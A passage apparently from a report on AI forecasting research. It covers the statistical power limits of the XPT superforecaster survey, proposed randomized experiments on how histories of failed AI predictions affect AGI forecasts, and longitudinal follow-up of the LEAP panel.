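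The XPT may have too few participants for a precise answer. About 32 superforecasters gave a date for advanced AI. If eight of them had cited past hype, their forecasts would have to differ from those of the other 24 by more than about 1.1 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A smaller but still important difference would probably go undetected.

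An experiment would avoid the problem of people choosing their own arguments. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to read either an accurate history of failed AI predictions or a neutral text of similar length, then ask both groups for benchmark scores and a date for AGI. A third group could read about AI forecasts that were too cautious. Researchers would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. LEAP has nearly enough experts to compare two groups, but with its 60 or so superforecasters, researchers could detect only a much larger effect.

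LEAP can also follow the same people over time. FRI plans to repeat earlier questions, identify the most accurate forecasters and examine what they believe about other subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated surveys of one panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise. If people who cited past hype in 2025 raised their forecasts less than others after seeing the same new results, that would be evidence that distrust made them slower to learn from AI's progress.
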